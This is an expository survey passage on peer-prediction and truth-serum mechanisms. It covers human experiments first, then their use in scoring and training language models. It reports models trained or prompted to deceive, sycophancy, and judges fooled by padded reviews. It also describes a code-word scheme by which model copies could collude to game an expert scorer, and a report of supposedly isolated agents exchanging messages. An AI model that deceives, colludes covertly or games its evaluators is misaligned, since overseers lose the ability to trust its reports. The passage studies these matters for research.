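Gao and colleagues wanted to know which equilibrium people would settle on. They recruited 3,533 people on Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot, and 1,988 of them played the final version of a game about Halloween.

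In the game, several children visit a house chosen at random. In half of the houses, 20% of the candy is M&M's and the rest is gummy bears. In the other half, 70% is M&M's. Each child secretly receives one piece. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays each one according to a table that depends on what the others say. The instructions stressed that the clown couldn't check their answers and that a child could report either kind, because workers on the site tend to worry that a wrong answer will cost them their pay.

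Players studied an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw how many of the others had claimed each kind of candy. Everyone received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average reward per round. The first payment table, for groups of three, compared each player with one randomly chosen partner:

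| Player's claim | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here. A player who got a gummy bear and expects honest partners earns $0.90 on average by saying so and $0.57 by lying. But players average $0.91 when everyone is honest, compared with $1.50 each when everyone always claims M&M's and $1.20 each when everyone always claims gummy bears.

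About a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. Only about 15% were honest throughout. By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of the games, and everyone was honest in at most 5%. A player with a gummy bear does better by lying once she expects more than about a fifth of the others to claim M&M's regardless of their candy, so the players who did this from the start were enough to give the others a reason to lie.

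Gao and colleagues then tried to make coordination harder. Their second table paid $1.50 for any match and $0.10 for any mismatch, so that the payments didn't make either answer stand out. Players settled instead on gummy bears, which made up 55% of the candy. Some said afterwards that this was why they chose them.

The next two tables were for groups of four and used the methods described earlier. One rewarded a lone dissenter, and the other paid little when all four gave the same answer.

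| Partners who claim M&M's | Dissent rewarded: M&M's | Dissent rewarded: gummy bears | Unanimity pays badly: M&M's | Unanimity pays badly: gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

Both payment tables kept players from giving unanimous answers, as the theory predicted, but neither made them honest. With the table that rewarded dissent, more than half of the players chose their claims almost at random. With the table that paid little for unanimity, about a quarter were always claiming M&M's by the end, probably because the $1.50 payment was in that column.

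A last group received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

| Payment | Average reward if all are honest | Average reward earned | Players honest throughout | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's match pays most | $0.91 | $1.13 | about 15% | 5% at most |
| All matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.05 | 32% at the start | under 4% |
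| Lone dissenter rewarded | $0.90 | $0.87 | 20% | none |
| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.57 | 16% | none |
| Flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | about 67% | played alone |

(Gao and colleagues can't observe a strategy directly, so they estimated each player's with a statistical model that lets her switch between rounds. A simpler count of who kept to which answer gave almost the same results for the equilibria.)

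This weakens the hope that people will choose the honest equilibrium because it is the natural one. The comparison with flat pay is less reliable than it looks, though, because the players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Gao and colleagues also ran the five versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random.

The game also made honesty effortless, since a player only had to repeat what was on her screen. A buyer rating a lens, by contrast, has to open the parcel and try it, and flat pay gives her no reason to do so. Gao and colleagues conclude only that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as little effort as strategic play. Niklas Lehmann, in the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that the game was very easy to exploit because players could learn to coordinate over many rounds. Such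 learning explains why some players switched, but not why others claimed M&M's from the beginning.

### Names that don't exist

Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have had better results. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, gave people lists of names, brands and technical terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, such as the film *School for Dogs*, and nobody told the respondents. Claims to recognise these items therefore measure how much people exaggerate or answer carelessly.

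In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people in university laboratories said whether they recognised each of 72 items and estimated how many others would. The experimenters told one group that the scoring system rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. The third of this group with the highest scores would get $25 each. The experimenters asked the control group for honest answers and told them that a randomly chosen third would get $25 each. Some people in each group were also paid 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them an incentive to claim they recognised items even when they didn't.

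In the second experiment, with 117 students online, the serum group earned 1.5 times their information score in dollars for every item, while the control group earned a flat 25 cents. After each answer, the serum group saw what both possible answers paid. Claiming to recognise an item earned an extra 25 cents.

| Share of items recognised | Control | Paid to claim recognition | Truth serum | Truth serum, and paid to claim recognition |
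|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The serum made the most difference to people with a reason to lie. It lowered false claims by 6 and 11 percentage points among people who were not paid extra for claiming items, and by 28 and 39 points among those who were. Weaver and Prelec had made sure that the serum's reward for honesty could exceed the gain from lying. In the first experiment, an honest respondent would have earned another $4.17 by claiming every item, while her one-in-three chance of the prize was worth $8.33.

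Some false claims were honest mistakes, which paying for honesty cannot correct. Among respondents paid under the truth serum, more than half said they knew the made-up grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% said they remembered a nonexistent film, *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*.

People in the first experiment didn't see their scores until the end, so they must have been responding to what the experimenters told them. People in the second experiment could also learn from the payments. Among those who were also paid to claim recognition, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points between the first item and the last.

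Weaver and Prelec ran a third experiment to test the payments without mentioning honesty. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents. The payments came from the second experiment. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier serum group, and they made fewer false claims as the survey went on. This suggests that the payments alone can teach people to answer truthfully, but the group was small and its comparison groups came from a different experiment.

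Whether the serum rewards honesty depends on how honestly other people answer. Under the serum in the first experiment, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average, and admitting ignorance scored 0.34. But among people who were paid to say they recognized items and were promised nothing for honesty, the same formula gave 0.23 for claiming to know an invented item and 0.08 for admitting ignorance. A center would therefore have been wrong to tell this group that honest answers would earn more.

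The second experiment was better protected from this problem. Gao's players were compared only with each other, but Weaver and Prelec started each group's scores with the answers of ten unpaid volunteers, who had no financial reason to exaggerate. The first paid respondents were therefore compared with people who were probably honest, and each later respondent with a mostly honest set of earlier answers.

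### Asking psychologists about their own research

Prelec and two co-authors had already used the serum on a more sensitive subject. In a survey published in 2012, they asked 5,964 psychologists at American universities whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 replied. Gao and colleagues describe the survey as the only earlier experiment designed to evaluate the incentives of such a mechanism.

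The survey was anonymous, so the reward was a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. One group read that the donation's size would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to an algorithm published in *Science*, and received a link to the article. The other group read only that there would be a donation.

With the promise, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% without it. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though a difference that small could be chance. There was no clear difference for the other seven practices. Nobody knows the true rates, so the higher rates of admission are evidence of greater honesty only because psychologists have little reason to confess to something they haven't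 done.

### Is it the formula or the promise?

Lehmann examined more than 25 mechanisms and calls the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". He advises against using them in science, policy or business yet. He argues that most tests of the truth serum didn't really test it, because they told people that honesty would earn them the most and left out the details. He calls this the intimidation method. People who believe the claim have the same reason to be honest whether or not a formula backs it. He compares the method to an old psychology technique in which researchers tell people they are connected to a lie detector.

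As a test of that promise, the evidence is fairly consistent. Lehmann concludes that it improves accuracy slightly but robustly, and his review includes these examples:

- Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared several incentive schemes for online raters who judged the quality of content. Raters who were told that honesty paid were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule.
- Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid more for heads and high numbers. The promise reduced exaggeration, but showing people their scores after each report added little.
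- In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who were actually giving money away donated 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they were under the serum.
- Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating to a public good. The share in favour was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical with the serum. Simply warning students about the usual exaggeration worked just as well.

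Weaver and Prelec also found that promising to pay people by the truth serum's rules worked better than having them sign a solemn oath to tell the truth before starting the survey.

But the promise doesn't always change answers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found no effect on what people reported about their health, well-being and languages, except that fewer people kept an answer the survey had preselected.

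According to Lehmann, only Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, and to some extent their second, provides evidence about the serum itself. For the multi-task mechanisms, he mentions two trials of a version of the payment for rare matches, one with students grading each other in a real course and one with online workers. In both trials, the researchers explained the rule's basic features and data quality improved slightly, but it isn't clear that the participants understood the rule.

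### A bet that fits in one sentence

Lehmann thinks complexity is the main obstacle and recommends simpler mechanisms. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee have since tested one for yes-or-no questions in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (2025). The center announces the share of people it expects to say "yes". Anyone who says "yes" earns the actual share minus the announced share, and anyone who says "no" earns the announced share minus the actual share.

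In the running example, the center would announce that it expects 65% of buyers to report "high". The buyer with the scratched lens expects 54%, so at one cent per percentage point she expects to gain 11 cents by reporting "low" and to lose 11 cents by reporting "high". A satisfied buyer expects 71%, so she expects to gain about 6 cents by reporting "high". Raters don't have to make a forecast, but they and the center must agree on the announced share.

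Baillon and colleagues first tested whether peer bets make people put in effort. They showed 210 American students ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and asked which box in each pair a virtual coin toss had chosen. Before answering, students could see one ball from the chosen box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received flat pay, one won 20 pence for each right answer and lost 20 pence for each wrong one, and one placed peer bets with similar stakes. Students with peer bets were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than students on flat pay. Paying for correct answers, which requires knowing the truth, raised the likelihood by 23 points, so peer bets had nearly two-thirds of that effect.

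Students who had done the counting usually gave the answer that their ball suggested, even on flat pay. The bet therefore increased effort, but it wasn't needed to make people honest once they had the information. Gao's players were similarly honest on flat pay.

The second study asked 642 students in Britain whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance in autumn 2020, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. The announced share was the previous week's result. If 44% had said "true" the week before and 70% did so now, a student who said "true" gained 26 pence.

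Students with peer bets were about 10 percentage points more likely than those on flat pay to admit having been in such a situation at least once in the past week. When Baillon and colleagues repeated the survey a week later with new students, the gap was 8 to 9 points. Showing last week's share to students on flat pay had no clear effect, so the difference came from the bet. The bet made no difference when students were asked whether it had happened at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to blame others for a second breach, which makes admitting it more embarrassing.

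Some students may also have bet on how frank others would be instead of reporting their own behaviour. The first week's announced share came from a survey on flat pay, so students who expected the bet to make others more open had a reason to say "true" regardless of what they had done. This can't easily explain the second week's results, because that week's announced share came from students who had also been betting. The rule also leaves room for collusion, because it cancels the bets only if everybody gives the same answer. If the announced share is 44% and 99% of students say "true", each student who said "true" earns 55 pence.

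### Whether to explain the payment rule

Explaining the incentives can make people less truthful even when lying gains them nothing. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule that pays in chances to win a prize, like the lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues proposed. Participants only had to report a probability that the experimenters had given them. When they received full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Most of the false reports were too cautious. This rule scores a forecast against a real outcome, so honesty was the best choice whatever anyone else did. Under peer prediction, raters also have to think about each other's reports, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

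The peer bettors also saw their full payment rule, and this seems to have helped them. They had much less opportunity to exploit the rule than Gao's players, who had two or three partners, many rounds and a table with $1.50 printed in one corner. Each peer bettor answered a question once, alongside many strangers, and saw the others' answers only when it was too late to react. A center that wants to explain its rule would be wise to change the reference raters often, keep recent reports hidden and start with a set of reports from people who have no reason to lie.

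It is easier to promise people that honesty pays without explaining the formula, and this seems to work for a single survey. It is riskier in a marketplace, where the same people rate repeatedly and can compare the promise with what they earn. Lehmann warns that people who discover the promise isn't quite true may stop trusting researchers' instructions altogether. For the truth serum and peer prediction, a center can truthfully promise only that honesty pays best on average if the others are honest. That promise gives a buyer little reason to be honest if he suspects that the seller bought half of the seller's reviews.

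## Scoring written answers with a language model's probabilities

In the mechanisms so far, raters choose from a short list of answers. If the lens buyer reports "low", the center doesn't learn that the glass has a scratch or that the parcel came late. Short lists can also distort incentives. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies raters whose experiences vary continuously and who report "high" only if their experience is above some threshold. The threshold is stable only if a rater exactly at it expects the same payment for either report. Otherwise raters near it switch reports, and the meaning of "high" changes. The paper finds that mechanisms that are truthful with two signals generally give the wrong incentives in this setting.

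A written review keeps details such as whether the buyer got a scratched lens or had a slow courier. Peer prediction requires the center to list every possible review with its probability, which is impossible for written reviews. A language model can supply those probabilities.

### The probability of a review

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a review gives the probability of the whole review. The center calculates this for Ben's review twice, once with Ana's review in the model's prompt and once without. Ana's score is the logarithm of the probability with her review minus the logarithm of the probability without it, so it is positive if her review makes Ben's easier to predict.

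Suppose Ben writes "The lens was scratched". The probabilities below are invented.

| Ben's word | No review in the prompt | Ana: "Lens has a scratch" | Ana: "Lens is perfect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| lens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| scratched | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Whole review | 0.00024 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |

Ana scores ln(0.012/0.00024) = 3.91 for the truthful review and ln(0.0006/0.00024) = 0.92 for the false one. The false review has a positive score only because it mentions a lens. A buyer who never opened the parcel could write "I ordered a lens" and score 1.61.

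The center can remove this reward by including the seller's listing in the prompt both times. "Lens" then has a probability of 0.50 in every column. The truthful review scores 2.30, the false one scores −0.69, and the review by the buyer who never opened the parcel scores 0.

If Ben had written that his lens was perfect, Ana's complaint would have lowered her score. As in peer prediction, honesty raises Ana's average score because the center applies the logarithmic rule to a forecast of Ben's report. If every review were the single word "high" or "low" and the model's probabilities were correct, an honest rater would average 0.015, the mutual information calculated earlier.

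### Paying for written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two payment rules. The Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism pays a rater the logarithm of the probability of her peer's review, given her own. Subtracting the log probability without her review would leave her incentives unchanged, because nothing she writes can affect it. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism also puts a summary of the item in the prompt, such as the abstract of a paper under review. Before scoring, a language model rewrites and summarises the reviews, so that raters gain less from sharing a writing style.

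The guarantee depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. Suppose that, whatever the rater has seen, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the peer's review and the model's forecast is at most ε. No report can have a higher expected score than a perfect forecast. An honest report scores at most ε below that in expectation, so the rater can gain at most ε by lying, and honesty is an approximate equilibrium. The possible gain also depends on how much effort a careful review takes.

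Even a small error in the model can give lying a higher expected score than telling the truth. In the running example, suppose the model's forecasts are too low, at 0.40 instead of 0.54 for a report of "low" and 0.60 instead of 0.71 for a report of "high". Its error is below 0.04 in both cases, but the lens buyer expects to score 0.029 more by reporting "high" than by truthfully reporting "low".

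The model's errors add up over a longer review. An average error of 0.01 per word comes to 2 points over 200 words, while the truthful and false reviews of the lens were only 3 points apart. Many of these errors don't affect Ana's choice, though, because they are the same whatever she writes. If the model underestimates how often Ben uses exclamation marks, for example, the error cancels when she compares her options.

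Lu and colleagues tested both rules on customer reviews from Yelp and on referees' reports for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On the ICLR data, human reviews scored highest on average, then GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5's. The version with a summary penalised machine-written reviews more than the version without one. Both models are old, and a current model might well write a review that predicts a referee's report better than another referee's review does.

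The rules also require access to the model's word probabilities, which not every provider reveals. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes a substitute that works with any model. The center shows the model two answers and asks whether they come from the same source. The more reliably the model classifies such pairs, the more information the answers share.

### Grading without a gold standard

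The same quantity can measure how good a review is, even if nobody is paying for it. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the researchers behind the payment rules, scores a review using only another reviewer's text, which may be mediocre. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) also uses a language model to score written answers, but compares them with a text known to be right.

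Their measure, GEM, is the difference between the two log probabilities, calculated after a language model has rewritten both reviews in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also puts a summary in the prompt. The subtraction keeps a reviewer from scoring badly just because her peer wrote something unusual, which is harder to predict.

Xu and colleagues treat one reviewer as better than another if adding noise to her reviews could produce the other's. They prove that, with enough reviews, the better reviewer's average score is at least the other's minus the model's error ε. The result doesn't rank two reviewers who notice different things.

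One test compared GEM with human judgment on about 180 reviews that students in a graduate course wrote of 30 project proposals. An instructor graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, but 0.30 without the rewriting step. GPT-4o's direct judgments of the reviews had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.54.

The direct judge was easier to fool. Xu and colleagues altered reviews of 300 ICLR papers in six ways. The first three alterations should lower a review's score, and the last three shouldn't raise it. The table shows how much each one changed the average score, in standard deviations.

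| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

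The judge rewarded padding and rephrasing only slightly, though the effect was statistically significant. More worryingly, in the third change it rated reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract above reviews by people who could read the paper. GEM and GEM-S penalised the model's reviews, and neither score rose significantly after any of the last three changes. But these tricks were simple and fixed, and a rater who could test many versions of a review against the scoring model might find more effective ones.

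Xu and colleagues then used GEM to grade reviews by language models. Several large models of the time scored higher than the average human reviewer, even when the abstract was in the prompt. When they added the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored higher than every model. The models' apparent advantage seems to have come from repeating the authors' points, which busy reviewers leave out.

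All these scores need some reviews by people. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submits text from GPT-4o, the method may rank GPT-4o highest. Like sorting items by a cue, putting a summary in the prompt removes the overlap the center anticipated, but it doesn't remove what the models have in common.

Two good reviews may also share less information than either contains. Suppose two reviewers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, each reviewer's answer carries 0.37 nats of information about the truth, but the two answers share only 0.22. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) makes the general point that what two peers share is only a lower limit on what each one reveals about the task. Information about the task includes anything visible in it, such as the number of spelling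 mistakes in an essay.

### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the log-probability score to answers written by language models, both to rank the models and to train them. (The next section covers their experiments.) They adapt a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu with three roles:

- The **source** is the model whose answer is being scored.
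- The **target** is another model that answers the same question, and acts as the reference rater.
- The **expert** is a separate model, often a much smaller one, that estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without the source's answer in view.

If A_s is the source's answer and A_t the target's, the source receives

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. The expert receives the sum of the same two logarithms. Each is a proper score for one of its forecasts, so the expert does best by stating both honestly. The target receives nothing, but participants take turns as source and target without knowing which they are, so they have a reason to answer well in both roles. The center adds up each participant's scores as a source over all targets and experts.

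(The algorithm as printed also pairs each participant with itself. That would reward strange answers, since an improbable answer becomes certain once the expert has seen it. The proofs leave these pairs out.)

The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. Its prompt includes the source's and the target's answers to a few earlier questions, and it predicts the target's answer to a new one. Qiu and colleagues expect well-informed sources to score well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who fails to solve it can't predict the answer of someone who succeeds.

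### When honesty pays best

Under the first theorem, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, which the center doesn't need to know.

The first half of the proof is the argument for peer prediction again, with the expert's forecast in place of the center's.

An honest source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, summed over targets and experts. If participants in another equilibrium distort their answers according to a fixed rule, the mutual information can't increase, so no participant scores higher on average than if everyone were honest. Participants who all relabel their answers in the same way still score just as high.

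This half works only if the experts know how participants distort their answers. In the running example, suppose everyone always reports "low". An expert who knows this is certain that the target will report "low", with or without the source's report, so the source scores 0. But without retraining, a language model may still treat "low" as a sign of a bad experience. The source's report then raises the model's probability that the target reports "low" from 0.35 to 0.46, and each source scores ln(0.46/0.35), or about 0.28, compared with 0.015 for honesty. With such an expert, the theorem doesn't rule out a lie that gives everyone a higher score than honesty does.

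Qiu and colleagues state that honesty is the best strategy for every agent, but their proof covers only the participants. An expert scores highest when answers are easy to predict. If every participant always says "low", an expert who knows this scores 0, whereas it scores −1.28 on average when participants report honestly in the running example. This matters little if the expert is independent of the participants, but it matters more if the expert is a copy of one of them.

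### Participants who disagree

Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so the second theorem allows each participant and expert to have its own prior, drawn from a common population. The center averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying. Qiu and colleagues explain that a large and varied pool makes it unprofitable to tailor a lie to particular individuals.

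Two limits on the priors are necessary. One restricts how strongly any participant's answer can predict another's, and the other restricts how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer. Call these limits I and L, both measured in logarithms. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, the number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ),

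where |A| is the number of possible answers.

Suppose a question has four options and nobody gives any option a probability below 1%. I and L are then at most about 4.6 each. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. (A step in the proof divides by ε² instead of ε, which would make these numbers several times larger.) If the answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the number of possible answers raises the requirement above seven million, even with the same I and L. Both would be much larger for real texts.

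So the second theorem gives a reason to use a varied pool, but it doesn't guarantee that a few models will write honest answers. Honesty here means giving the answer a participant privately holds, so if all the models have learned the same mistake, they do best by repeating it.

### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems concern a participant that lies on its own initiative. The first also compares honesty with other equilibria, but only those in which each participant bases what it writes on its own private answer. Participants that coordinate through other information can do better than they would by being honest.

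Suppose two copies of a model end every answer with a code word, chosen from a list of 1,000 by a secret rule that depends on the question. Without the rule, an expert gives the target's word a probability of 0.001. Once earlier answers have shown that the two copies' words always match, the expert gives the target's word a probability close to 1 whenever it has the source's answer. Each copy gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, without giving the expert any information about the question. Rewriting the answers in a standard style, as Lu and colleagues do, would remove a code word but not an agreement about which false claim to make.

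Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to later research. They suggest looking for guarantees like those for computer networks that keep working even if a limited share of their machines fail or send false messages.

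## Whether language models become honest raters under these scores

What honesty means for a language model depends on how the score is used. A developer can retrain the model on the score, which can change the model even if it has no information about the score, whereas a payment can influence a human rater only if she knows about it. A center can also describe the score in the model's prompt as a payoff, or leave the model unchanged and use the score to decide whose reports to keep.

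Training makes answers that scored well more likely, whether or not the model understands the formula or is trying to score well. An honest model here is one that has learned the habit of reporting what its own reading of the evidence supports, even when something in the prompt favors a different report. A truthful equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will produce this habit, because the model may start out dishonest, and training moves it in small steps toward whatever scores better at the time.

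A payoff described in the prompt works more like a payment to a person. For it to encourage honesty, the model has to work out which report earns the most points, expect the other raters to be honest, and try to earn points. The model then chooses whether to be honest within a single conversation, where a message from the seller may offer something better. Qiu and colleagues write that their theorem also applies to models that reason about how to maximise their scores while answering, but their experiments don't test this.

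A center that uses a score as a filter scores the reports after they are submitted and discards the low scorers. This gives the raters no incentive unless they learn about it, so the filter favors honesty only if honest reports already score higher. If developers then train their models to pass the filter, it becomes a training reward.

### Retraining a model that had learned to lie

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered in free text, and one was prompted to give false but convincing answers. SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller, was the expert that supplied the probabilities.

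The 8-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 50.8%. The researchers first spoiled it by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used the peer-prediction scores to build 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps on peer scores | Share of the loss recovered |
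|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The abstract describes this as recovering most of the drop, which slightly overstates the result. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since accuracy hardly changed between 3,200 and 6,400 steps. Qiu and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, building pairs from the scores of 1 to 10 that a language model judge gave each answer. Pairs from a judge with 7 billion parameters helped less than peer scores that used the tiny expert.

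Three of the four copies were honest, so true answers usually matched other answers. The researchers also fixed the pairs before training began, so the spoiled model could not try new kinds of answer on the expert and keep the ones that fooled it. This experiment applied rather little optimisation pressure, although the researchers conclude that peer prediction withstands it. The same training had hardly any effect on unspoiled models.

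### Telling honest reports from false ones

The score worked best as a filter when the expert was much weaker than the models being scored. Qiu and colleagues prompted some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ratings from a model acting as judge predicted honesty worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

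Their explanation is that a capable expert can often answer a question itself, so it has little need of the source's answer when it predicts the target's. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a false answer harms its forecast more. They found similar trends when the participants came from different model families, with as many deceivers as honest models. They also found them with MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval.

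But with one honest and one deceptive copy, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. The share was lowest when an expert with 3 billion parameters scored a model with 7 billion, and highest when an expert with 7 billion scored a model with 1.5 billion. This doesn't fit the idea that weak experts do better.

An honest rater can still be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also checked how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The table shows these correlations, where 0 means no relation.

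| Size of expert or judge | Peer-prediction score | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They point out that a correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tends to be low. That can explain why the figures are small, but not why two in the middle column are negative. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones, so a center that kept the highest-scoring answers would tend to keep the wrong ones. Results also varied by subject. Across categories of question, average score and average accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

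Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several models as the expert on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. That seems sensible and probably necessary, but it means the center needs some trusted assessments after all.

### When most of the raters lie

The appendix on collusion varies the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies mostly still scored higher, although the results were mixed with three deceivers. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others didn't change generally lowered its own score.

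Each of these copies was told to lie and wrote its answer separately, so they weren't colluding the way human raters can. If they had agreed on one false story, their answers would have predicted each other much better, and the weak expert might have rewarded them too.

A center that runs its raters separately as a precaution still has to check that they are isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

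### Resisting a user's opinion

Language models have a weakness called sycophancy, in which they give the answer a user seems to want, much as a kind buyer gives a seller the rating the seller hopes for. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy by using the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward.

The experiment used 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered each training question 64 times and each time also predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The 64 responses served as the serum's group of raters. Training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then made the model more likely to give responses that scored above the group's average.

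Suppose the user insists on "false", but 48 of the 64 responses say "true". If the group predicted 65% "true" and 34% "false", the information score is ln(0.75/0.65) = 0.14 for "true" and ln(0.25/0.34) = −0.31 for "false", so training favours "true". If the group predicted 80% "true" and 19% "false", the scores are −0.06 for "true" and 0.27 for "false", so training favours the user's opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues expected such reversals early in training, before the predictions became accurate, and sycophancy did rise for a while.

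Training reduced the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, about as high as when the same method trained the model on the correct answers. Although the test had only 100 questions, luck with the questions is an unlikely explanation for these changes. But the researchers trained each version only once, so another run might turn out differently.

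Two of the runs, including one that used only the information score, ended with the model giving the same answer to everything. Once all 64 responses agree and correctly predict that agreement, every score is zero, so the scores provide no training signal.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other payment rules. The payment for rare matches reduced sycophancy, but the robust truth serum for small groups and a randomised variant of it did not. All four rules have a truthful equilibrium, so having one is evidently not enough to reduce sycophancy. The researchers suspect that the reward has to rise as an answer gets rarer, though they call this a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset.

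Multiplying the payments to human raters can outweigh their laziness or a bribe, but multiplying the rewards has no effect on a model trained with GRPO when the peer score is the only reward, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Training then depends on how the responses in a group score relative to one another.

The 64 responses all come from one model reading one prompt, so they can't correct something that the model believes wrongly. The reward can only bring its answers closer to its own belief. (Swapping "true" and "false" would earn just as much, but training is unlikely to end up there if the model starts out mostly honest.)

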